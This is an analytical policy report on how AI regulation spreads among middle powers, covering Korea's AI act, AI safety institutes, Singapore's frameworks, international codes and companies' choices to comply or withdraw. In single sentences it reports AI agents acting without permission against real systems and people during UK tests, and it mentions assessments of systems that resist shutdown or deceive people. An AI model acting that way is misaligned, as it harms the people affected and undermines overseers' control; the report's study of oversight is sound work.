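The ministry published a draft decree in September 2025 and explained it to the press on the 17th. According to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, its threshold of 10^26 reflected the US national security memorandum and was less strict than the EU's. No Korean or foreign model met the standard at the time, though the ministry expected some to do so soon.

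In November, the Ministry of Science and ICT attributed the threshold to advances in AI and to "overseas regulatory trends (such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard)" in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A footnote compares the EU's figure with the one in California's Senate Bill 53. In December, the ministry kept the decree largely as drafted and rejected calls to suspend the duties, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

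California's law cannot have been the model, because the governor signed it on 29 September, after the ministry had announced its figure. The bill had been public since January, so officials may have known of it, but in November they used the law mainly to support a choice they had already made. The federal precedent was also weaker than it looked, because President Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day before Korea promulgated its act.

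The drafters' own account shows that they took the number from the United States and that they knew the EU's figure and did not choose it, but not why. They are unlikely to have learned from results, because neither figure had a record to judge and 10^26 did not yet apply to any model. The ministry said its general aim was the minimum necessary regulation, taking account of the growth of the domestic industry. This suggests that the motive was competition, and that the American figure served as a respectable precedent for the lighter option. Officials explaining a rule to the press have reason to stress precedents over lobbying, so the drafts and correspondence might show a different motive.

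Korea also changed the effect of crossing the threshold. Crossing it there does not by itself trigger the safety duties, whereas in the EU a developer above the threshold has to argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk.

### Borrowing before there were results

Brazil, Chile, Korea and Kenya wrote their AI laws before any regulator had applied the EU's duties for high-risk uses, the part of the EU act that other governments borrowed most, so they could not have known how well those duties worked. Brazil's bill dates from 2023, and Chile's government introduced its bill on 7 May 2024, two months before the EU published its act. Korea's National Assembly voted on its AI law before the first EU prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Kenya's bill came a year later, but the high-risk duties were not due to start until August 2026, and the EU then postponed them.

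Officials could learn from the reasoning behind the EU's text and from which parts provoked opposition in Brussels, but they could not learn from its results. A government that copied the text in 2024 also ended up with a version that the EU later revised.

Emulation fits better, because several of the drafts come from countries that may struggle to apply them. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding duties in Schwab and colleagues' sample, and three of the four are in the lower half of the sample's ranking by economic, military, diplomatic and technological weight. Governments with larger AI industries have mostly chosen voluntary measures. Schwab and colleagues suggest that regulation may become less ambitious as the AI industry grows, but they leave the question for later research.

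This pattern also has a domestic explanation. A country with no large AI developer loses few jobs by regulating developers, and its companies have less reason to lobby against the bill. Governments have also long regulated medicines and machinery by risk, so a country could sort AI the same way without copying Europe. The strongest evidence of copying therefore concerns individual texts. One of the two Chilean experts whom Schwab and colleagues consulted described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the AI Act.

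A country that copies European data protection law can receive an adequacy decision, but copying the AI Act brings no comparable general benefit. A Chilean company that sells AI in Europe must comply with the EU's act whether or not Chile has copied it. This may help explain why governments have introduced European-style bills more readily than legislatures have passed them.

### Chile's hearings and the argument over enforcement

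Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed Chile's AI bill at its public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, and both Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form. Opposition from all three groups suggests that the text itself suited few people in Chile, and is harder to attribute to a fear of losing investment than opposition from companies alone would be. The study does not record the groups' reasons.

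One of the experts preferred to rely on authorities that already know their sector, which in this expert's view can keep up with the technology better than a legislature can, though with some loss of democratic control. Chile's consumer agency, for example, recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. There is similar evidence from other countries. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued its AI guidance as advice, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In Japan, companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", according to the expert interviewed there. Australia's action against nudify services also relied on an existing regulator that could already fine companies.

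These cases support the critics of borrowed statutes, who doubt that a poorer state can enforce a text written for the EU's institutions. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit auditors, but none of this exists yet. The country's national strategy promises an incident-reporting channel, which the government has not set up. A regulator with no staff able to test a model would have to rely on what the developer tells it.

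Schwab and colleagues use finance to illustrate the limits of relying on existing regulators. A financial supervisor can act quickly, but only against the firms it licenses and usually only for the harms it already polices. An AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not trigger any duty to report. Okolo and Raji, whom they cite, add that regulators' rules are less permanent than legislation. A general statute would cover those gaps if someone enforced it.

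Supporters of a borrowed text can also argue that enforcement may come later, as the privacy agencies did in Ecuador and Indonesia. Shared terms might let a small state rely on another country's regulator. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal by Iradukunda for countries to keep a database of serious incidents and share it with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and restrict their models. The database would sort incidents by the harm categories in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Kenya could take part without copying the whole act, as long as it used the same categories. Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda, and that the AI Office is short of resources.

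Some governments that could enforce strict AI rules have decided not to, which critics overlook when they treat enforcement as a question of capacity. Korea has the money and officials to enforce its law but has chosen low penalties and a period without fines. Most of the AI safety institutes that richer middle powers have created can test models but cannot compel a developer to change one.

### Has anyone copied Korea?

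Vietnam shows the clearest sign of interest in Korea's AI act. The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025) summarises the act at length, including its definitions, list of high-impact uses, national AI committee, safety institute and support for small companies. The summary is dated 1 October 2025, about ten weeks before Vietnam's National Assembly passed its own law, but the English version describes the Korean act as already in force, so it may have been written later. It is good evidence that Vietnamese officials studied the act, though a ministry may summarise a foreign law without intending to copy it. Vietnam's law uses the EU's term, "high-risk AI", rather than Korea's "high-impact AI", but the Korean act could still have influenced other parts of the text.

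Taiwan is a less likely case of borrowing from Korea. Like Korea's law, Taiwan's is a basic act that combines AI promotion with principles, and it passed almost exactly a year later. But Taiwan's government published a draft in July 2024, five months before the Korean vote, and basic acts are a familiar form of law in Japan, Korea and Taiwan.

By the end of July 2026, only the EU and Korea among the twenty jurisdictions had made any duty depend on a property of the model itself. Schwab and colleagues call Korea the regional outlier and say it differs from Japan and Singapore about as much as either side differs from the EU. The countries best placed to follow Korea, with similar industries and close trade ties, have preferred guidance, testing tools and procurement conditions.

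Those who see Korea as a possible model value its industrial policy most. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르 2025), the Korean edition of a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the act the first to combine AI strategy, promotion and regulation. It suggests that other countries could follow the act's provisions on data infrastructure, industrial clusters and training. A middle power might also copy the rule that a company that has met equivalent duties under another statute, such as the one on digital medical products, does not have to meet them again. Foreign companies above certain revenue or user thresholds must name a local representative, which gives the ministry someone in Korea to contact. Korea has also shown that a middle power can, at least on paper, put binding safety duties on foreign developers of the most capable models.

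ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects to the regulatory half of the AI Basic Act. It criticises broad definitions that catch ordinary software, and labelling rules and compute thresholds that it considers blunt. CCIA (2025), which represents American technology companies, raised similar complaints about the act's decree. Both organisations generally want lighter regulation. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-impact and high-performance, which makes it subject to two sets of duties. This drafting problem would trouble supporters of strict rules too.

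For a government mainly concerned with severe risks, the gaps in Korea's act matter more than its burdens. The act names no catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons or loss of human control. Neither the act nor its decree requires developers to report serious incidents, though a draft notice on developers above the compute threshold was out for consultation in mid-2026 and may partly fill this gap. It is also unclear how much testing the act requires. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but in the body of the study they count Article 30 of the act as such a duty.

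Korea's industrial provisions may be easier to copy than its safety duties because they do not depend on foreign developers complying, though they require public money and an industry to support, which Korea has and many middle powers lack. The safety duties work only if developers want to keep access to the country's market. Fines cannot begin before January 2027, so other governments do not yet know whether a foreign developer would change anything because of the Korean law.

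## Safety institutes, voluntary frameworks and treaties

Several governments have acted on a statement they signed in Seoul in May 2024, while Korea's AI act, passed seven months later, has no clear imitator yet. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, ten countries and the EU agreed to support public institutes that test advanced AI and to link them in networks. The statement carries no penalty and offers no market access. It came from officials who regularly meet, read each other's drafts and sign common documents. Rules that spread this way are usually soft law, meaning guidance, codes and principles with no legal penalty of their own.

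### How AI safety institutes spread

The UK launched the first AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's researchers measure what the most advanced models can do and how well the models' safeguards work. The United States announced its own institute the same week. The table shows which governments followed and where each put its institute.

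| Jurisdiction | Launched or announced | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | The science ministry |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, the federal standards agency |
| Japan | February 2024 | An existing government IT agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A university research centre |
| Canada | November 2024 | The industry ministry, with outside research bodies |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state research institute |
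| India | January 2025 | A group of universities and research bodies |
| France | January 2025 | Several existing state agencies |
| Australia | November 2025 | The industry department |
| Germany | June 2026 | Two existing regulators, for now |

None of these institutes can compel a company to do anything. The UK institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory basis. Of the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied, eleven have an evaluation body, and only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Even so, testing can reveal problems. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during testing, nineteen times in ten runs.

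Safety institutes have spread partly because they cost little. Most governments housed theirs in an organisation they already had. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" body that draws on the cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. It was reportedly operating within two months of the government's decision. The US institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

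The nine middle powers without an evaluation body include Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which have drafted the strictest bills in the sample. An institute is harder for a poorer government to afford than a bill, because it has to hire people who can test a frontier model. Israel, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates could presumably afford an institute but don't have one either.

Signing the Seoul statement predicts which middle powers have an evaluation body better than wealth does. All nine middle powers in the sample that signed it now have one, compared with two of the eleven that did not, India and Switzerland. This comparison overstates the statement's influence, because governments already planning an institute had the most reason to sign. Britain and Japan had already opened theirs when they signed, and Canada had promised money for one the month before.

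Germany is a better test because it signed the Seoul commitment in 2024 but took no visible action for two years. Pralle and colleagues write that the June 2026 decision to create an institute implements that commitment and draws on the British institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that AI security gained wider attention during a debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, against the country's financial system. This domestic debate may explain why Germany acted in 2026, and the Seoul commitment may explain why it chose an institute rather than some other response.

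The absence of duties on companies probably matters more than the low cost. German interest groups argued for a clear separation from regulators so that developers would trust the institute, and the government gave it a purely non-regulatory mandate. A testing body without legal powers needs that trust to get access to unreleased models. The British AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Smaller countries have less to offer developers, and their visible gain from the other institutes is advice on how to test.

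The spread of safety institutes looks mostly like emulation among allies. Most governments copied the British institute before it had much of a record, so they can't have been judging its results. Competition probably doesn't explain the spread either, because companies are unlikely to leave a country for lack of a safety institute. Learning becomes more plausible once the institutes exist and their staff work on the same technical problems.

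### Why the network dropped the word "safety"

In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. Its ten members are the UK, the US, Canada, Australia, France, the EU, Kenya and three Asian countries: Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Kenya is a member although it has no evaluation body of its own. India, Germany and Switzerland each have one but were not listed as members in 2026.

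The network completed its first best-practice document, a guide for outside evaluators, in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose benchmarks that suit the purpose of a test, keep results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities, as well as what to log. The guide builds on a NIST text, so nine other members now share a method that began as an American draft. Individual institutes also write for the group. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, and Canada's has published advice on which results evaluators should publish and which they should withhold.

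None of these topics covers the test result a model would need before its release. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in national rules, where governments name many kinds of test but rarely set a passing score.

The UK and the US renamed their institutes first, and the international network and Canada followed. The UK's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025. In June the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by his department, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Canada's institute took a nearly identical name in 2026.

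The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official explanation that the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The order of events also fits the group adjusting to the United States, its largest member, though nobody has published evidence that the US government asked for the change.

The American body changed its name again after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It is now called CAISSI. Its duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include making voluntary testing agreements with developers and representing the United States abroad against "burdensome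 and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A network that includes CAISSI is unlikely to draft binding rules for American developers. The centre's own position is also weak. ABC News reported that by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

### Singapore's frameworks and the ASEAN guide

Singapore promotes its voluntary AI rules abroad. One aim of its National AI Strategy 2.0 is to become an international partner on AI governance, which the government considers important for Singapore's position as "a trusted hub", according to Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*.

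Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, two years before the EU proposed its AI Act. The framework advises companies on internal governance, how far people should be involved in automated decisions, management of data and models, and communication with customers. In 2022 the government added AI Verify, a testing toolkit with no pass mark. A company runs technical tests on its own system, answers questions about its procedures and receives a report it can show to customers.

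Singapore's later texts deal with generative AI. A 2024 framework proposes a baseline of required safety tests and, eventually, a way of accrediting testers. It also recommends that companies report serious incidents above a threshold, which it does not set. The 2025 AI Verify framework covers the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It contains one of only six provisions in Schwab and colleagues' sample under which developers would assess that risk before release, and the other five are the EU's. None of Singapore's texts on testing binds a company, and the only firm commitment is the government's own promise to test frontier models.

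The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, at a meeting of digital ministers that Singapore hosted. The guide's recommendations to companies cover the same four areas as Singapore's framework, in the same order. Its 2025 supplement on generative AI follows the nine topics of Singapore's 2024 text. Singapore's texts came first, so ASEAN almost certainly borrowed from them. In Weyland's terms, the region adopted a specific model rather than a general principle, which is unusual for AI rules.

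The model was easy to accept because the guide is voluntary and each government decides what to do with it. But it did not determine which laws countries in the region would pass. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, passed a binding statute less than two years later and took the statute's central term from the EU.

Singapore also tied AI Verify to frameworks that companies were more likely to know. In October 2023 its media and technology regulator and NIST published a "crosswalk" between the toolkit and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. The crosswalk is a table that matches each item in one document to its nearest equivalent in the other, so a company that already follows the American framework can see which of Singapore's checks it has largely covered. Singapore later did the same for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. These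 crosswalks made Singapore's toolkit easier to follow without requiring changes to the American framework or the ISO standard.

Agreement is also easier on technical matters. In May 2025 Singapore brought together more than a hundred experts to write the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. According to Yang, the experts limited it to technical research and left out policy.

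### The Hiroshima Process

Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies to start the Hiroshima AI Process. That October, the G7 published a code of conduct with eleven actions for companies developing advanced AI. They include testing models for risks before and after release, publishing the models' capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. Schwab and colleagues call it the first multilateral text to define its scope by capability. Earlier ones, such as the G20's 2019 principles, covered AI in general.

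Sixteen of the twenty middle powers in the sample belong to the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, whose members support the code's aims. Membership places no duty on a government or its companies, so it is evidence that governments accept the process but very little evidence that anyone follows it.

The OECD added a reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, secure their models, report on them publicly, govern themselves, mark AI-generated content, and support safety research and wider social benefits. The OECD published the first twenty reports that April, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, and several smaller organisations. Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer was among them.

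The companies write their own answers, and the OECD does not verify them. The answers can show that a developer uses outside testers, but not how hard those testers tried to make the model misbehave. Reporting to the OECD is still a modest form of spread, since an American developer is answering questions drawn from a code that Japan sponsored. A change in the companies' conduct would be stronger evidence. Some already published similar information, so answering may have required little extra work.

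### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, which produced the data protection treaty Convention 108, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The Council's member states and the EU negotiated the text with eleven other countries, five of them Latin American. The rest included the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Israel. No African, South Asian or South-East Asian country took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a general problem in which international frameworks gain momentum while most of the countries expected to adopt them are absent.

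According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), eighteen countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty by March 2026. The signatories include the UK, Switzerland, Ukraine, Canada, Japan and Uruguay, but none had ratified it. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members. By comparison, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted its non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

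Ratification would still not put a new duty on developers of general-purpose models. The treaty is technology-neutral, and its obligations fall on states. They must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights and democratic processes, and must provide for risk assessment and remedies. For private companies, each state can either apply the treaty's rules directly or take other appropriate measures. A country with data protection, discrimination and consumer law could argue that it already does much of what the treaty requires. States can also exclude national security activities.

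This may make the treaty easier to join, but it also removes much of the incentive to join. Convention 108 could give its members easier access to foreign data, and the AI treaty offers no equivalent benefit.

### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of voluntary texts expect them to become law over time. Schwab and colleagues cite a forecast by Hodes of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared tests, then standards, then market expectations that work like regulation. The African Union's AI strategy fits this expectation, since Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that prepares for a binding regional instrument. Critics think a voluntary text lets a government appear to act and reduces the pressure for a law.

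Some voluntary provisions have become law. Singapore replaced its voluntary privacy code with a binding law. The EU wrote its legal definition of an AI system to match the one in a non-binding OECD recommendation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models, and in 2025 California's Senate Bill 53 required large developers to publish such frameworks.

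A testing method may also have spread from the UK to the EU. Human uplift testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon. Schwab and colleagues found it in only two texts, the UK institute's 2024 account of its methods and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act. The dates are consistent with the EU borrowing from the UK, but both texts could have drawn on the same scientific work.

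Middle powers have made voluntary texts binding mainly on bodies they already control. New South Wales requires its own agencies to use its AI assessment framework, which includes questions about whether a system resists being shut down or deceives people. Japan's guideline on buying generative AI requires conformity checks and tests from suppliers to the government, with new checks after a major model update. Neither document requires anything of foreign developers unless they want a government contract.

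A voluntary code meant as a first step can end up taking the place of legislation, as happened in Canada. In September 2023 the government published a code for generative AI to cover the gap until Parliament passed its AI bill, but the bill lapsed and the code remained. The Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that the code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

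In the United States, President Biden's executive order turned some of the companies' voluntary commitments into reporting duties, but President Trump revoked the order. In September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. His administration had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models the month before but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

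Middle powers may also prefer soft law because they doubt they could enforce anything stronger. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by a Brussels think tank with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, attributes their position to the concentration of AI in foreign companies. On this view, without a voluntary text they would have no rule at all. Korea is the main counterexample, though it has not yet had to enforce the duties it places on foreign developers.

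The safety institutes are the best evidence so far for the substitute view. Almost three years after the first one opened, no government outside the EU had given its institute power over developers. Korea's AI act provides for its institute but gives it no such power. This could change, since Singapore's privacy code took ten years to become law. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill has a reason to oppose such powers, because a company that expects to be inspected may stop offering its models for voluntary tests.

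## Whether companies apply a small market's rule everywhere, only there, or leave

A developer can stop sending models to a safety institute it dislikes, but a binding deployment rule leaves it three lawful options: change the product for every country, make a separate version for the country with the rule, or withdraw from that country. The rule spreads in practice only if the developer changes the product for every country.

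### The company's choice as an inequality

Let π be the yearly profit a company makes in the country before paying for compliance. F is the yearly cost of making a version that complies, and S is the extra cost of keeping that version separate from the one sold elsewhere. H is the profit the company would lose in other countries if it gave everyone the compliant version. The company stays if:

π > F + the smaller of S and H

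If a company stays in a small market, it applies the country's rule everywhere when that costs less than keeping a separate version for that country, and only in that country when the separate version costs less.

The country's size matters mainly through π. It largely determines whether a company stays, but has little effect on whether a company that stays will follow the rule abroad.

Suppose a company makes a profit of €1 billion a year worldwide, with 2% of its sales in one country. If profit is proportional to sales, that country brings in €20 million and the rest of the world €980 million. The table shows how the company would respond to four rules, with amounts in millions of euros a year.

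| Rule | F | S | H | Cheapest way to comply | Profit left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI images and block some requests | 1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | Separate version | 18.5 | Complies only there |
| Test the model before release | 5 | Nothing to separate | 0 | One test of the one model | 15 | The test covers every country |
| Retrain the model, losing 1% of profit elsewhere | 8 | 60 | 9.8 | One retrained model | 2.2 | Retrains for everyone |
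| Retrain the model, losing 2% of profit elsewhere | 8 | 60 | 19.6 | One retrained model | −7.6 | Leaves |

The last rule would drive the company out of this country but not out of a market with 20% of its sales. That market would bring in €200 million, and losing 2% of the other €800 million would cost €16 million. The company would retrain its model for everyone and keep €176 million.

The inequality leaves out some costs that are hard to price. Complying in one country may encourage others to demand the same, which is a reason to leave, but leaving means rivals face one less competitor in that market. A company might also ignore the rule if the likely penalty is lower than the cost of complying. Korea's maximum fine, for example, is far below every compliance cost in the table.

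### Bradford's five conditions

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the five conditions under which Anu Bradford expects companies to follow EU rules outside the EU:

1. The market is large enough that companies want to be in it.
2. The regulator has the capacity to design rules and impose them.
3. The rules are strict enough that a product meeting them will probably be legal elsewhere.
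4. The target is inelastic. Almada takes this to mean that regulation does not much change demand. Bradford's original contrast was between consumers, who stay where they are, and capital, which can move.
5. The product is indivisible, so the company cannot cheaply sell one version in the EU and another elsewhere.

A small market fails the first condition but can meet the others. It needs only one demanding provision to be the strictest jurisdiction on some point, and Almada argues that even the EU's AI Act may not be stricter than other countries' rules, because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights. Consumers in a small market such as Chile are no more likely than those in Germany to move abroad for a better chatbot. Regulatory capacity varies. Australia's eSafety has staff and can seek large fines, while Kenya's proposed AI commissioner doesn't exist yet. Indivisibility depends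 on the product and on what the rule covers, so a small country can choose to regulate something that companies would find hard to vary by country.

A small market can therefore get companies to make only changes that cost them little. Hugging Face's new terms of service cost little to write and probably lost it few customers elsewhere, so it had no reason to write a separate set for Australians. The nudify company left Australia because the rule targeted what it sold, and complying might have eliminated most of its Australian profit.

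### What companies can split by country

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "early forking" for changing a basic feature of a product early in its development, which may force the company to maintain two sets of technology. Forking late is cheap because a developer can add a label, filter, age check or disclosure document to a finished model and switch it on for one country. Following a rule about training data in only one country requires an early fork, since the company has to train a second model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, falls in between because it changes the model's behaviour for much less than the cost of a full training run.

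Tests can't be split by market in the same way. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities, the result applies to that model wherever people use it. A second country that wants the same test can ask for the report.

Whether a second country can use a developer's report depends on how the developer wrote it. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing its first report under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which it can write for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can use. Christoph proposes a standard summary of the version tested, how much access the testers had, the methods they used and the hazards they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the test was good enough without ordering another. Without a common format, each jurisdiction will design its own and the team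 will have to write several reports.

According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of a second article, Christoph was more doubtful by April 2026 that EU requirements would spread. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the way they collected and stored data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system running for other countries. An AI provider can offer the same model everywhere but give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The second tier costs little because the expensive part, the model, already exists. Where official guidance is vague, companies also build compliance systems on their own reading of the rules, and these become costly to merge later.

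Iradukunda had argued nearly the opposite in October 2025. The argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself rather than to products built on it, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. Schwab and colleagues also summarise this view. Meta, a major developer, refused to sign the code in July 2025.

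Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they appear to, because Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models. Safety rules may eventually require changes to those models, and EU requirements could then shape practice elsewhere if the EU specifies them early enough. The remaining dispute is over how much of the code requires changes to the model itself. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists some of the code's example measures, such as filtering training data, changing a model's behaviour, releasing it in stages and giving tools to the businesses that deploy it. Filtering data changes the model for everyone, but a developer can stage a release by opening access in one country before another. Since these measures are only examples, a developer that wanted to keep Europe separate could rely on the ones that are easy to apply only there. Iradukunda's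 case is therefore strongest for testing and training data, and Christoph's for access and paperwork.

Christoph's comparison with the GDPR is also open to question. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* attributes the GDPR's influence abroad to legislatures that copied it, rather than to companies that applied it worldwide. If that is right, AI rules could still spread through legislation even if every company followed each jurisdiction's rules only in that jurisdiction.

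### The 2022 forecast and what has happened since

Siegmann and Anderljung adapted Bradford's conditions to forecast which parts of the proposed AI Act companies would follow outside the EU. They thought this was particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal technology and some systems that sort people by biometric traits, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They expected duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity to spread most.

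Most of this is still untested, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. Siegmann and Anderljung also saw a modest chance that companies would keep labels on AI-generated content in other countries, since removing them might look dishonest. It is too early to judge that prediction either, because the labelling duties began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

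They did better on foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. They foresaw that the EU might add rules for these models, which it did, and thought that developers might follow such rules worldwide. The code now requires its signatories to write a safety framework and evaluate their models before release. But companies had already promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit, so they might have done some of this without the code.

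Enforcement will provide a better test. From August 2026 the Commission could use its powers over developers, including the power to recall a model (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An order to change a model would force a large developer to choose openly between changing it for everyone, making a separate European version and withdrawing from the European market.

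The prediction that other governments would copy the Act has held up less well. CEPA found few imitators, which is closer to the limited effect that Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* forecast. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) instead presents the Act as one of several approaches that interact in a cooperative and open-ended way. Korea's law, which uses a number from American rules and a partly European list of sensitive uses, looks more like that.

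### What privacy policies show about splitting

Companies can vary a privacy policy by country more cheaply than almost anything else they produce. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, studied eleven AI providers, including OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, in five countries. They collected 74 versions of the providers' privacy policies and 115 related documents, the latest from August 2025. They compared each policy with its previous version sentence by sentence and sorted the resulting 3,463 edits by hand.

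The policy edits were concentrated in sections on the data a company collects itself and sections written for particular countries or groups of users. OpenAI has a separate policy for Europe. Product launches and regulators' actions drove most of the changes, though companies often responded to regulators after a delay. This fits Christoph's view that companies will use different paperwork in different places.

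Other findings point towards a single text for everyone. Some providers replaced the names of specific laws with broader phrases, which can serve several countries at once. This makes legal influence harder to trace, because a policy that no longer names the GDPR may still follow it. Providers also reused one another's clauses with small changes, so wording that one company wrote for a European regulator could reach another company's users in Asia. A policy records what a company says about its use of data, which may differ from what it does.

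### Services withheld or removed

Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for Europeans to object to training on their data. None of these changes required a new model. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, as Tao and colleagues note. Italy is a mid-sized market, but it was enforcing the GDPR, so OpenAI had to expect other European regulators to raise the same complaints.

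Meta stopped carrying news in Canada over a law that Canada had adapted from Australia's. In February 2021 Australia's parliament was about to pass a law requiring platforms to bargain with publishers over payment for news. Facebook, as Meta was then called, removed news from its Australian service and restored it about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill. Canada passed its law in June 2023, and Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram there that August. The block was still in place two years later. Google had also threatened to remove news in Canada but agreed to pay C$100 million a year instead.

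The difference came from how much profit depended on the regulated feature. Market size can't explain it, since Canada has more people than Australia and Google kept news in Canada while Meta dropped it. Meta could stay in Canada without news, which by its own account made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, but a search engine without news would be a worse product. Meta may also have feared that paying in Canada would bring similar demands from other governments. A company loses little by withdrawing when a rule covers a small part of its product, so if a country's safety rule applies only to one optional feature, such as a voice mode, companies may stop offering that feature there.

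Companies have also delayed AI products in the EU, which has 450 million consumers. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July. Apple held back its AI features in 2024, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and released them on European iPhones in April 2025. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after Ireland's data regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and launched a reduced version in March 2025. The licence for Meta's Llama models that process images also barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly.

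These cases concern data protection and competition law more than the AI Act, and the companies had an incentive to blame regulation for delays that may have had other causes. Most of the products arrived within about a year. The EU could expect companies to come back because its market was worth the work. A country with 2% of sales might wait longer, or receive nothing until sales in a larger market have covered the cost of the compliant version.

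### Regulating local businesses instead

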